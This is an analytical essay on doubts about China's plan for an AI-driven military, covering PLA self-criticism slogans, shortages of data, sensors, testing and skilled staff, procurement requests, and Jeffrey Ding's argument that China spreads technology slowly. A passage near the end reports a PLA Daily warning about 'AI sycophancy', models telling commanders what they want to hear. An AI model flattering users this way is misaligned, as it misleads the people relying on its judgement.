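# Doubts about China's plan for an AI-driven military: stated ambitions and actual capability

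## What China's military has promised, and its criticism of its own officers

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. Its leaders expect artificial intelligence (AI) to transform war, and they plan to use it throughout the force, from individual weapons to command posts. They call this program intelligentization. Many foreign analysts doubt that the PLA can carry it out on schedule, or that a force full of AI would fight as well as the plans assume. Much of their evidence comes from Chinese sources, including the PLA's own newspapers, which for years have printed complaints that its officers are not capable of commanding a modern war.

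### Three stages and three dates

Chinese planners divide the PLA's modernization into three stages. Mechanization gives soldiers engines and armor, as in a tank. Informatization links weapons, sensors and units through information networks, such as a data link that passes a drone's picture to the tank's crew. Intelligentization adds AI and related technologies, such as software that recommends which of several crews should fire.

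The three stages are meant to overlap. Xi Jinping chairs the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the PLA. He has told the force to speed up the "integrated development" of all three by 2027, its centenary, according to *Mapping the Recent Trends in China's Military Modernisation 2025* (2025), a report from the Indian think tank ORF. US officials link this 2027 goal to the ability to take Taiwan by force. Xi wants modernization complete by 2035, and *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (Eli Tirk, 2026) ties the requirement for an intelligentized force to that year. The PLA is meant to be a "world-class military" by mid-century.

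It is less clear how anyone would know that the PLA had met its goals. Dennis Blasko (2019), in *PLA Weaknesses and Xi's Concerns about PLA Capabilities*, noted that no Chinese authority had yet defined "world-class military." Blasko is a retired US Army intelligence officer who served as an attaché in Beijing, and the paper is his testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress. The AI stage is even less well defined. Researchers at NIDS, the Japanese defense ministry's institute, date the proposal for "intelligentized warfare" to 2019 and say the PLA is still researching how to fight such a war. Tirk describes a 2035 force that uses AI to shape the flow of information and so win freedom of maneuver. This aim sets no number of units or level of performance, so Chinese leaders could announce success on almost any evidence, and a sceptic would struggle to prove failure.

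The dates reflect an ambition to overtake the United States. In 2011 China's defense minister, Liang Guanglie, told his American counterpart that the PLA was at least two to three decades behind advanced countries. A military that far behind has reason to welcome a new kind of war in which its rival's experience and older equipment matter less. *Military Theory System with Chinese Characteristics*, an Indian study, says Xi is eager to use the present period for "leapfrog development." Writers in the military press strongly emphasize AI's role in this effort. Jamestown Foundation's *New Quality Combat Forces Underpin Military Modernization* cites a December 2025 PLA Daily article that gives algorithms a role in every step from finding a target to destroying it, "enabling victory before the battle begins."

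### Five slogans

PLA Daily, the official paper of the Central Military Commission, also publishes much gloomier articles. Blasko found two kinds of self-criticism in it and its sister publications. Some articles describe what went wrong for a particular unit in a particular exercise. Others repeat general criticisms of the whole PLA, which are shortened over time into numbered slogans. An article on training may mention "the five incapables" without listing them.

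Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard professor, counted the PLA Daily articles that contained each slogan through 2018.

| Slogan | In use from | Meaning | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two incompatibles | 2006 | The PLA is not modern enough to win a local war under "informatized conditions," and not capable enough for its "historic missions" | 120 |
| Two inabilities | 2013 (a revival from Deng Xiaoping's time) | The PLA lacks the ability to fight a modern war, and officers at every level lack the ability to command one | 169 |
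| Two big gaps | 2013 | The PLA's modernization lags far behind the country's security needs, and far behind the most advanced militaries | 78 |
| Three whethers | 2014 | Will the PLA always obey the party? Can it win when the party and people need it? Are its commanders fit to lead in war? | 27 |
| Five incapables | 2015 | Some commanders cannot perform five basic tasks of command | 163 |

"Informatized conditions" are the conditions of war between networked forces, and the "historic missions" are wider duties that Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, gave the PLA. Hu's slogan first appeared in a New Year's Day editorial (Blasko, 2013, *The "Two Incompatibles" and PLA Self-Assessments of Military Capability*). It concerns the force as a whole and appeared in an average of about nine articles a year, compared with about forty-one for the five incapables and twenty-eight for the two inabilities. Under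 Xi, then, the criticism has shifted toward the people in command.

In October 2015, PLA Daily printed the five incapables in full, writing that some commanders, once away from their headquarters staff, cannot size up the situation, understand what their superiors intend, make operational decisions, deploy their troops or deal with the unexpected. English summaries, including Blasko's own, usually leave out the condition about being away from staff, which makes the criticism broader. The Chinese sentence describes officers who depend too much on their staffs, rather than officers who cannot command at all. That narrower fault would still be dangerous in a war where an enemy would try to destroy headquarters and cut communications.

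The counts in the table add up to 557. Blasko refers to "over 500 articles" in his main text, but explains in a footnote that many articles contain several slogans. An article with three slogans is counted three times, so the number of separate articles is between 169, the largest single count, and 557. Johnston also left out articles that spell out a criticism without using its slogan, so the figures miss some of the self-criticism. PLA Daily has recently published around 17,000 articles a year. The most frequent slogan, at forty-one articles a year, would appear in roughly one article in four hundred.

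Reports from individual units are more concrete. A battalion commander who lost a 2018 exercise with the PLA's newest tanks explained he and his officers had studied only what the older tanks could do. When the PLA set up joint regional headquarters in 2016, a staff officer complained he and his colleagues, top performers in their old posts, had become elementary students of joint operations, in which army, navy, air and missile forces fight under one command. In the navy, senior "instructor captains" sail with ship captains to guide them. A destroyer flotilla commander, answering a proposal in 2018 to end this "baby-sitting," agreed that captains must learn to command alone but wanted to move cautiously. Some army battalion commanders still try to run a "one-man show," although the reforms gave them a staff for the first time.

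Johnston's series stops in 2018, and nobody seems to have published a continuation, but the slogans remained in use. All five were still current in the Pentagon's 2023 report on the Chinese military, which Taipei Times summarized. Tirk cites an April 2025 PLA Daily article on using political training to correct the "five incapables".

PLA Daily has also published longer critiques. In November 2025 Victoria Herczegh, in *China's Military Self-Critique*, described a PLA Daily essay on "profound deficiencies" in integrated joint operations. According to the essay, equipment, personnel, training and battlefield systems had not reached "deep integration," and an overhaul was needed to catch up with "formidable adversaries." Six months later PLA Daily warned that troops may lack the training to operate new weapons, including unmanned systems, according to The Star's *Can PLA training catch up with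 China's rapid weapon development?* (2026). Herczegh and The Star both call such frankness rare, but Johnston's counts suggest that it is closer to routine and that foreign reporters notice only some of it.

Joint operations remain the most persistent worry. K. Tristan Tang (2026) reached the conclusion in the title of *The PLA's Joint Operations Training Reform Remains in an Exploratory Phase* from a front-page PLA Daily article about joint training in southern China. The Jamestown Foundation's *Emphasis on Battlefield Execution Supports 2027 Goal* similarly concludes, from articles published in February 2025 and June 2026, that the PLA still recognizes deficiencies in its ability to fight jointly.

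### The "peace disease"

The PLA last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam. In 2009 Zhang Youxia, then commander of a military region in the northeast, said openly that the PLA had seen no combat for many years while war was going on all over the world, and that the gap with foreign militaries was "growing day by day." Zhang later rose to vice chairman of the Central Military Commission before falling in the purges of senior officers. Lianhe Zaobao's *PLA units pledge to root out toxic influences and entrenched problems* (2026) reports that the party confirmed his expulsion in October 2026.

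Chinese military writers use the term "peace disease" for the habit, formed during a long peace, of training as though war will never come. Blasko (2019), in *The Chinese Military Speaks to Itself, Revealing Doubts*, describes its symptoms as shortcuts, bad habits and going through the motions. Johnston traced the term to the late 1980s and counted about 565 uses of it and two related phrases, "peacetime habits" and "peacetime practices," in PLA Daily between 2012 and mid-2018.

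The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, a fact that doesn't depend on newspaper slogans, but it is harder to judge how much this inexperience matters. Herczegh points out that American forces learned to fight jointly after failures in Vietnam and in Grenada in 1983, which led Congress to reorganize the services' command in 1986. The PLA has to find its mistakes in exercises, and it also lacks recent combat data for training AI. But exercises can teach a good deal if the opposing side is free to win, and no living American officer has fought a navy and missile force of China's size either.

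### How far to trust the criticism

The slogans are used to make people train, so they have to sound alarming. In 2016 the army gave the five incapables as the reason for seventeen large exercises, and in the summer of 2018 all four services ran sessions for senior officers on the same faults. Blasko suggested in 2013 that officials might also use the two incompatibles to justify bigger defense budgets. The criticism of "some commanders" never includes a percentage. Blasko reads its constant repetition as a sign that "some" means too many. That inference is weak, because party leaders would also repeat a warning about a fairly uncommon fault if they thought it could lose them a war.

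Once officers understood that their superiors wanted them to discover problems, some began to do so for show, often presenting the same problems that earlier exercises had turned up. PLA writers criticized this practice in early 2015, a few months before the five incapables appeared, and named it the "problem show". The practice makes the number of complaints an unreliable measure of incompetence, because a rise could reflect worse officers, stricter inspectors or more officers reporting problems for show.

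This self-criticism can also be read favorably, because an army that records its mistakes can correct them. Blasko called the practice "a professional approach" in 2013. PLA Daily's *决不带着问题上战场* (2026), roughly "never carry problems onto the battlefield," reports that exercises have become more frequent and intense, and that units attach more importance to reviewing them afterward. In January 2019 the Central Military Commission advised that honest errors made while taking the initiative should not hold back an officer's promotion. If superiors apply that advice fairly, officers have less reason to hide what went wrong.

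A tougher test of learning is whether one unit's solution reaches the others. Exovera's *PLA Service Articles Published in July 2025* (2025), a survey of a month of PLA articles, found little sign of this. The problems were ones the PLA has had for years, mostly in battalions and smaller units. Each article described how the unit had "solved" its problem, but none explained how the solution had entered guidance for the whole service. A newspaper may be the wrong place to look for changes in regulations. Some of the repetition also occurs because conscripts serve two years, so units keep starting again with new people; Blasko compared their officers' lives to the film *Groundhog Day*. Still, the survey makes it hard to take the volume of self-criticism as proof of improvement.

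Blasko has argued several times that the criticism is not a trick to make foreigners underestimate China. Almost all of it is in Chinese, and units appear to study it in compulsory political sessions. China's defense white papers, which address foreigners, leave the slogans out. A deception would require the PLA to mislead its own troops about their readiness, year after year, to fool the few outsiders who read the military press. This argument is a little weaker than when he first made it, because the Pentagon now lists the slogans in public and Chinese editors know that foreigners are reading. A little of the bad news also appears in English. Li (2026), in *Chinese PLA steps up joint training*, a story in the state-run Global Times, mentions that a destroyer's crew found gaps in their ability to detect very low-flying targets under jamming. But Blasko's main point stands, and the Pentagon's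 analysts judged in 2023 that the self-assessments "represent genuine anxieties" and would probably speed up modernization.

There is similar evidence from outside the Chinese press. For *Peace Disease*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) interviewed military personnel from the United States, Taiwan, India and other places who had dealt with the PLA directly. They expect the PLA to have trouble in a major war with joint operations and with striking targets not planned for in advance. They also see a risk of confusion because military commanders share authority with political commissars. They say openly that they were looking for weaknesses, but they also found improvement "almost across the board."

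Tirk, who works at a US Air Force research institute, draws a more worrying lesson from some of the same Chinese newspapers. He thinks an army that devotes its political training to the five incapables is serious about war. That is compatible with Blasko's reading. The self-criticism is good evidence that senior leaders believe they have an unsolved problem with command, but poor evidence of how many officers are deficient or how they compare with American officers, since PLA Daily has no reason to count American officers' failings.

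### AI as a remedy for weak command

If commanders are the weak point, software might help them. A decision support system sorts incoming information and proposes options. That is much of what a headquarters staff does, so the system has clear appeal for an officer who falters without his staff.

In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Jaehwan Lim (2026) argues that Xi's purges and the PLA's enthusiasm for AI both come from Xi's distrust of his commanders, and that he hopes machines will compensate for them. Lim searched the full text of more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for Chinese terms about AI, command and party control. The number of articles on AI rose from 967 in 2018 to 2,513 in 2025. Over the same years, the number stating that the human commander keeps the final decision, or the responsibility for it, rose from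 45 to 153.

The second figure grew only slightly faster. Statements affirming human command went from about one in 21 AI articles to one in 16. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, so most of the increase in these statements came with the increase in coverage of that subject. The paper's editors continued to include the principle of human command as coverage of AI grew.

Lim acknowledges that articles were selected by combinations of keywords and nearby phrases, with no human reader or trained classifier to check the sense of each one. A passing mention therefore counts as much as a long essay. Because PLA Daily publishes nothing without official approval, the counts show the position that the institution keeps endorsing. They are not evidence of what officers privately think, or of how much a commander in a real command post defers to what is on the screen. They also do not test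 Lim's larger claim about Xi's motives. AI coverage would probably have grown after 2018 even if Xi had trusted all his generals, because the technology was advancing so quickly.

The remedy also does not fit the complaint well. PLA Daily's writers allow machines to sort sensor data, draft options and save time but reserve the decision for a human, and making decisions is one of the five things that some commanders supposedly cannot do alone. An officer who misjudges a situation is also badly placed to notice when the software has misjudged it. Troops may instead ignore the software, since the PLA Daily warning of May 2026 mentioned limited trust in new systems and poor coordination between people and machines.

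Lost communications are another problem. PLA Daily's *从"捂伤疤"到"立靶子"* (2026), "from hiding scars to putting up targets," describes an exercise by a unit of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force that also answers to the Central Military Commission. The opposing side jammed the unit's communications for nearly twenty minutes. The command post could not issue orders, the forward squads fell into disarray, and the unit lost. The squads could not have reached software on a headquarters network during that time either, so software meant to help an officer cut off from his staff would have to run on equipment he carries.

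## Shortages of data, sensors, testing and skilled people

To build a military AI system, engineers collect data from sensors, label it, train a model on it and test the result. Troops then have to connect the system to their networks and learn to use it. Chinese specialists have described problems at each of these steps.

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covered 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022, of which 59 discussed obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of the 59, defense industry employees wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12.

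These articles are several years old, and they record what their authors believed. Many of the authors had no access to secret programs, and those who did could not write about them. Bresnick also counted recommendations as evidence of a fault, because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. If an author called for better sensors, Bresnick took this to mean that the author thought the existing ones were poor. The resulting count probably includes some veiled criticism, but it also includes ordinary advice that engineers everywhere give.

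Nearly all the articles predate ChatGPT, and their description of AI as fit only for narrow tasks is now badly outdated. Their complaints about data and equipment are less outdated, because a more capable model does not supply missing data such as recordings of enemy submarines.

### Data from an army at peace

Part of the data shortage comes from poor record-keeping. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that some military data existed only on paper and that units seldom digitized it. Copying by hand introduces errors, and paper records can't be used to train a model until someone digitizes them. Other authors complained that the PLA kept poor track of the data it owned, so a unit or contractor might not know that a useful recording existed. The services also had trouble sharing data with each other.

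Money and firm orders can fix most of that. The PLA's lack of combat data, a result of its long peace, is harder to fix. Several authors warned that exercises, the obvious substitute, lack the scale and intensity of combat. A model learns the patterns in its examples, so if the "enemy" in every exercise is a Chinese ship of a familiar type, the model learns to recognize Chinese ships.

Exercise data may also be false. When officers stage "problem shows" for their superiors, the resulting records misrepresent what happened. Runway, an Australian air force website, summarizes an article arguing that political pressure distorts the data the PLA's AI systems depend on.

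A war would produce plenty of data, but much of it would be hard to label. A label is the correct answer attached to an example, such as "this radar return came from a destroyer." After a missile strike far out at sea, nobody may know whether the return came from a destroyer, a decoy or a merchant ship. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025), a Japanese army colonel, reviewed about 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023 and found that 132 dealt with military AI. In some of these, contributors pointed out that reconnaissance reports and intercepted messages arrive without labels, and that enemy deception mixes false data with true.

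Articles more recent than those in Bresnick's collection still describe a shortage of data. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), from the research organization RAND, reviewed more than 100 articles published from January 2024 to July 2025 in 16 journals and newspapers connected with the PLA. Researchers writing in these publications described a scarcity of real-world data, especially for underwater operations and complex air combat. They proposed collecting more data, standardizing how different systems take measurements, generating synthetic data and designing algorithms that can learn from small samples.

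Some PLA Daily writers hope to do without combat data. According to Takagi, their favorite precedent is AlphaZero, a program that mastered the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. They expect an AI to learn about future wars in the same way. But the rules of Go are short and completely known, so AlphaZero's games against itself were real games of Go. A simulated war is only as good as its assumptions about how an enemy's radar, missiles and commanders behave, and the PLA lacks the facts to base them on. FPRI (2025), an American think tank, similarly objects that the PLA's simulations leave out the chaos of real combat.

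Simulation can still help train people and rehearse known situations. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, expects it to help train inexperienced troops and, eventually, a "command brain," which PLA researchers consider a long way off.

The United States has a similar problem. The Pentagon acknowledges in its AI strategy that it has difficulty using its data. American forces have not fought a navy like China's either, so their advantage in combat data is smaller for a war over Taiwan than their record suggests.

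### Sensors and false alarms

The vice chairman of a Chinese sensor industry alliance wrote that China makes many kinds of sensors, but that their quality is well below that of sensors from the best foreign makers. He was asking for government funding, which gave him a reason to stress the weakness. Other authors complained that underwater sensors were not capable enough, and that sensors at sea had trouble telling military ships from civilian ones in crowded waters. Several authors worried about camouflage and false targets.

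Suppose that 1,000 ships are in an area of sea and 20 of them are warships. A classifier, software that sorts images into categories, finds 95% of the warships and wrongly flags 2% of the other ships. It correctly flags 19 warships, but it also flags about 20 of the 980 civilian ships. Although both error rates look low, about half of its alarms are false because civilian ships far outnumber warships.

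Now suppose the enemy uses decoys and conditions differ from those in the training data. The classifier finds only 80% of the warships and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. That gives 16 true alarms and 98 false ones, so only one alarm in seven is a warship. A commander who fired on every alarm would waste most of his missiles on civilian ships and decoys, and would not target the four warships the classifier missed.

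A second sensor would help, even with the same poor error rates. If it checked each of the 114 ships that the first one flagged, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first sensor's, it would confirm about 13 of the 16 warships and only about 10 of the 98 false alarms. More than half of the remaining alarms would then be real, but about seven of the 20 warships would be missed. A decoy that fooled both sensors would remove much of this benefit. The PLA would also have to combine the readings quickly, and according to the papers Bresnick reviewed, it had difficulty integrating information from radar, sonar and electro-optical sensors.

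### Networks, standards and tests

Combining sensor readings requires a network that can carry them. Drones produce more and more video, and the authors complained that links had too little bandwidth and too much delay. Much information stayed on the aircraft or vessel that had collected it. Jamming can cut a drone's link to its ground station, and long-range data links underwater are close to impossible. Some authors therefore wanted vehicles that could operate with less communication, while others wanted better networks, including 5G and networks that reorganize themselves when a drone is lost.

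Wang and colleagues also found many articles on these subjects in the more recent journals, and concluded that communication remains a significant challenge. The volume of research is weak evidence for this, because every advanced military pays for research on bandwidth and jamming. The complaints about old equipment and data stuck on single platforms are stronger evidence.

Even a fast link is of little use if the machines at each end record data differently. Common standards solve this by specifying, for example, how every drone reports a target's position and the time of the sighting. According to the papers Bresnick reviewed, the PLA's standards for intelligent weapons were at an early stage, and developers were building unmanned boats and submarines without robust standards. One writer complained of development in "scattered and chaotic conditions." Some pointed out that the US military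 had delayed expanding its own unmanned forces because its systems could not work together.

Nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation that a war might produce. Tests are also expensive, and the PLA lacked standards for what counts as a pass. A drone may work well alone but fail in a swarm, so the authors wanted tests of each component and then of the whole system.

A badly designed test can be worse than no test. If the invented classifier, with its original error rates, were tested on 500 warships and 500 civilian ships, it would give 475 true alarms and 10 false ones. Testers would report that 98% of its alarms were correct, but in the sea with 20 warships, half its alarms would be wrong.

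Bresnick lists data, sensors, standards and testing as problems that may be especially relevant to the PLA, and includes trustworthiness and network security among the problems the PLA shares with the US military. The study is good evidence that Chinese specialists saw these problems, but it did not systematically compare the two countries, so it provides little evidence about whether American specialists would describe fewer.

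### The people who build and use the systems

There is less evidence on technical staff. Workforce problems came up in the articles Bresnick read, but the study left them out. In CEPA's *China Bets Big on Military AI*, Bresnick wrote that it was unclear whether the PLA had the technically skilled workforce it would need. Nouwens lists a lack of talent among the significant obstacles to AI in command. Neither gives a number, and there seem to be no public figures for 2025 or 2026 on how many AI specialists join or leave the PLA. The claim that the PLA cannot compete with technology companies for engineers is plausible, since most armed forces struggle to do so, but this is still mostly an inference.

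PLA Daily warned in May 2026 that troops may lack the training to operate new weapons. Wang and colleagues found a similar concern in the journals about officers' understanding of AI. An instructor at the Nanjing Army Command College wrote that users must know how to ask a model suitable questions and recognize its limits, because the model cannot take responsibility for the consequences. Others proposed a standard curriculum, a library of worked cases and temporary postings to big civilian projects that use AI. The proposal for a standard curriculum suggests that the PLA still did not have a satisfactory one in 2025.

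The PLA has taken some steps to address the shortage of skilled people. In June 2025 it announced an engineering university for its Information Support Force, which runs the PLA's networks, with ten majors that include big data. The university is largely an upgrade of a former college of the National University of Defense Technology. The announcement shows that leaders care about training in these fields, but it is unclear how many more graduates they will get.

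The PLA also lacks a professional maintenance force. Some of its researchers want humanoid robots to repair equipment in the field and carry 3D printers for making spare parts. These robots would need maintenance themselves, and the same researchers admit that power supply, motion control and unreliable algorithms are obstacles.

Skilled users matter more as the software becomes more persuasive. On June 9, 2026, PLA Daily warned about "AI sycophancy," the tendency of models to give users the answers they want. The newspaper called it a "severe threat" and blamed the way developers train models on human feedback, according to *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026). A sycophantic model can support a decision that a commander has already made and leave out the alternatives. A commander who already struggles to assess a situation might get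 better arguments for his own mistake.

Takagi found that PLA writers discussed AI's limits at length, including biased data, loss of control and accidental escalation, in much the same terms as American writers. They still want to bet on AI because they expect it to produce new forms of war in which many of the old problems will no longer matter. One writer compared these problems to the horse manure in London's streets, which stopped being a crisis when cars replaced horses. Takagi compares the PLA writers to the air power theorists of the 1920s, who thought bombing alone could make a country surrender.

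### What the PLA is buying

PLA purchasing documents give a different picture from the complaints found in journal articles. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, concentrating on those for command, communications, surveillance and targeting. None was for a major weapons system. Many involved small sums and allowed only three to six months for the work, which suggests that the PLA is trying out many ideas cheaply.

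The requests were specific. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. Others were for software to recognize submarines from sonar data, track ships by combining several kinds of sensor, and strengthen weak sensor signals. The PLA was seeking help with many of the faults described in the journal articles. The requests show that it had noticed these problems and found some money to address them, but they also suggest that in 2023 or 2024 it did not yet have satisfactory solutions.

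A request is only the first step toward a working capability. A company has to bid, win the contract and deliver something that works. The PLA then has to test it, buy it in quantity, connect it to other equipment and train people to use it. A three-month project can fail at any of these points, and the small budgets suggest that the PLA expects many to fail. Probasco and colleagues say they do not know which projects produced workable systems or how well any of them performed.

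The 9,000 requests cover anything that might support AI, including data collection and suitable hardware, not just weapons. The total excludes classified purchases, which may include the most advanced systems. The paper does not count requests by type, and outsiders cannot easily do so because the documents are no longer online.

The data shortage will slow some of these projects more than others. Many requests were for software to translate foreign documents, follow the news or predict unrest. General language models can do much of this with public text, and some requests named models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But a system that identifies an American destroyer by its radar emissions needs recordings that are not on the internet. The PLA could therefore make fast progress with AI for office work and intelligence analysis, but much slower progress with targeting.

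CSET's researchers have changed their emphasis as their material has changed. CSET summarized Bresnick's December 2024 Foreign Affairs article, *The Obstacles to China's AI Power*, as an account of heavy investment and significant remaining challenges. In *China's AI Arsenal*, published in the same magazine in March 2026, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul wrote that their analysis "shows that the PLA is delivering."

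The 2026 article supports that phrase by noting that the PLA is developing drone swarms and asking manufacturers to build robots. This is evidence of effort, and a month earlier the same three writers had said they could not tell how successfully the PLA was adopting its new technology. The article also repeats the main points of the sceptical case: the PLA has little combat experience, lacks many of the data sets it needs, such as the electromagnetic signatures of radars and weapons, and still has trouble integrating AI across the force. Its strongest argument for progress is that quick experiments will teach the PLA something even when they fail. That is reasonable, provided that someone tests the results honestly and keeps the data.

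Some of the change in emphasis probably comes from the difference in document type. Journal articles often describe what is missing, while an office that publishes a request for proposals is by definition taking action. The PLA may well have made progress between 2022 and 2024, but comparing these two kinds of document cannot measure it.

In a RAND review, Wang and colleagues found reports from several parts of China of units using AI to manage supplies, as well as many accounts of AI in education and simulated training. They found only conceptual discussion in PLA publications of the two uses closest to the idea of intelligentized war: faster battlefield decisions and cooperation among many autonomous machines. Secrecy could explain some of this difference, since supply management is safer to write about than targeting.

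In January 2026, Chinese state television reported that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology were testing swarm software on real drones, and that one operator could control more than 200 of them as they flew in formation and divided up tasks. Tests on real drones are a much stronger sign of progress than a journal article. But university researchers ran them, and the report does not show that an ordinary unit could fly the swarm while an enemy was jamming its links.

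## Jeffrey Ding's argument that China spreads new technology slowly

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks that Chinese scientists and firms invent a great deal but most Chinese businesses are slow to adopt new technology. If he is right, and if the PLA resembles the rest of the country, its prototypes are a poor guide to how soon it will have an intelligentized force. A drone swarm that works for university researchers, for example, may need years to reach ordinary units.

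Ding was already sceptical in 2018, when he called Chinese academic writing on AI and revolutions in warfare "largely abstract and speculative" in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Shephard Media's *Deciphering China's AI militarisation* quoted the phrase. His judgment has held up only in part. The PLA's published writing on AI in combat is still largely conceptual, but its recent purchase requests are quite specific.

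### From invention to everyday use

Ding's argument starts from the claim that AI is a general-purpose technology, one with many uses across an economy or an army. *Engines of Power* (2021), by Ding and Allan Dafoe, borrows a definition from economists. Such a technology has great scope for improvement and a wide variety of uses in many industries, and its full benefits depend on changes in other technologies. Screws don't qualify because, although nearly every industry uses them, they only fasten things. Electricity does qualify, and its full benefits depended on changes in factories. Owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. Most of the gain came later, when they gave each machine its own motor and changed the factory's layout. Electric motors supplied under 5% of the installed horsepower in US manufacturing in 1899 and 55% by 1919.

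A country therefore gains little from inventing a general-purpose technology if few of its firms adopt it. In *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies* (2023), his testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, Ding distinguished innovation capacity from diffusion capacity. The first is a state's ability to produce advances that are new to the world, and the second is its ability to spread and adopt existing advances. He acknowledged that the two often go together, since inventors have a head start in using their inventions. But a country can be stronger in one than the other, because countries also adopt foreign technology. Ding cites an estimate that knowledge from abroad accounts for 93% of productivity gains in developed economies.

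Ding argues that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it is strong at innovation but weak at spreading new technology, so analysts who count patents, papers and research budgets will overrate it. In the ChinaFile interview *U.S. May Be Overstating China's Technological Prowess*, he cited an Australian think tank that placed China ahead of the United States in 37 of 44 technologies, using only measures of innovation. He discusses the Soviet Union as a historical precedent in a peer-reviewed article, *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024), and in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024). He argues that Western analysts overestimated Soviet science and technology after the Second World War because they looked at inventions and neglected adoption.

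Ding blames the remains of central planning for China's slow adoption of new technology. He found that Chinese businesses were late to adopt cloud computing, industrial robots, smart sensors and industrial software. An international index of access to information technology ranked China 83rd, 67 places behind the United States. Ding allowed some exceptions, including mobile payments and high-speed rail. High-speed rail makes it harder to apply his argument to the PLA, because the state planned the railways, paid for them and built them in huge quantities, much as it equips an army. But central planning is less helpful for adopting military AI, because an army has to fit AI to hundreds of different jobs, while a railway has one main purpose.

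### What the index and the university count measure

Ding's main figures come from the 2020 Global Innovation Index, in which the World Intellectual Property Organization ranks countries on many indicators. Ding sorted these into innovation indicators, such as the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three firms, and diffusion indicators, such as links between businesses and universities. He then averaged each country's ranks within each group, so a lower number is better.

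| Country | Average rank, innovation | Average rank, diffusion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 | 33.4 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 | 15.0 |

China ranks only about two places behind the United States on innovation, but about 20 behind on diffusion. The United States also ranks lower on diffusion than on innovation, by about 15 places, probably in part because of the indicators. A very large country needs only three excellent universities and three big corporate spenders to do well on some of the innovation measures, whereas links between businesses and universities, a diffusion measure, have to be common across the economy. If this effect is the same size for both countries, it leaves about 18 places of China's 33-place gap unexplained. Income probably explains some of the remainder, since China is much poorer per person and firms in poorer countries tend to adopt new equipment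 later.

Averaging ranks also discards information. A country that ranks 20th on all five indicators and one that ranks 5th on four and 80th on the last both average 20, though only the second has a serious weakness. Ranks also don't show how far apart countries are. If 30 countries have adoption rates between 60% and 63%, a country could climb 30 places by gaining three percentage points. And Ding chose how to group the indicators, so another researcher might group them differently and get other averages.

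A difference of 20 places is still large enough to take seriously, and the evidence on factories and software supports the same conclusion. But these figures describe the Chinese economy in 2020 or earlier, so they cannot show how many Chinese firms now use language models, which is the kind of adoption that matters most to the current argument.

For AI itself, Ding counted the universities that employed at least one researcher with at least one paper at a leading AI conference. In 2020–2021, China had 29 such universities and the United States had 159. The number matters to Ding because spreading a technology takes many competent engineers, and a country can't train them all at a few elite institutions. He also noted that between 2015 and 2019 the United States produced more than twice as many AI papers coauthored by academics and company researchers as China did.

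The university count measures the spread of AI research better than the supply of engineers. A university with thousands of AI students counts the same as one with fifty, and a college can teach people to install and maintain AI systems without publishing anything. The count is also too early to reflect China's main reform, an undergraduate major in AI that the education ministry approved in 2018. The first students to take the full four-year course would have graduated in about 2022, and Ding thought it too soon to judge these programs.

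### From the economy to the army

Ding told the commission that his testimony had "less bearing" on military power, where analysts might be right to put innovation first. He repeated the caveat to the Senate intelligence committee in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023). A government can put its best engineers to work on a few weapons even if technology spreads slowly through the rest of the economy. The Soviet Union, Ding's own precedent, was slow to spread technology through its economy, yet it built a nuclear arsenal to match America's.

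Nuclear weapons have narrow uses, however, while the PLA wants to use AI everywhere. Ding and Dafoe list the Chinese word for intelligentization with "electrification" as names for this kind of broad change. They argue that a general-purpose technology transforms armies slowly, through many separate applications, and most helps those that can draw on a strong civilian industry in that technology. *Engines of Power* tests this argument on electricity.

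Even leading militaries adopted new technology slowly. The British navy introduced electric firing of guns in the early 1870s, but it took until 1914 for about half its battle fleet to have a central director who could fire all of a ship's guns with one trigger. Aircraft first carried radios in the First World War, but the German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. PLA commanders could have a similar motive for resisting AI, particularly if Lim is right that Xi hopes it will make up for officers he distrusts.

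To see who gained most from electricity, Ding and Dafoe compared Britain with Russia. Britain had a strong electrical industry, and in the First World War its navy read German signals and tracked German submarines by their radio traffic. Russia had been the first to jam an enemy's radio in combat, in 1904, and its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent officers to study them. Its military trained scientists, sponsored research and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported critical parts. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had twenty-five telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Germans could read Russian marching orders, and they captured 100,000 men.

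Ding and Dafoe use submarines to check whether Russia was simply backward at everything. Submarines appeared at about the same time but had few uses outside war, and Russia came much closer to Britain with them. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, some of them as good as any foreign design. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because submarines ran on electric motors when submerged and Russia depended on Germany for their engines. Ding and Dafoe also admit that one historical case supports only limited generalization.

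They draw several predictions for AI from it:

- Many modest improvements in communications, intelligence and logistics will matter more than autonomous weapons.
- A wide supply of AI engineers will help a military more than a few star researchers.
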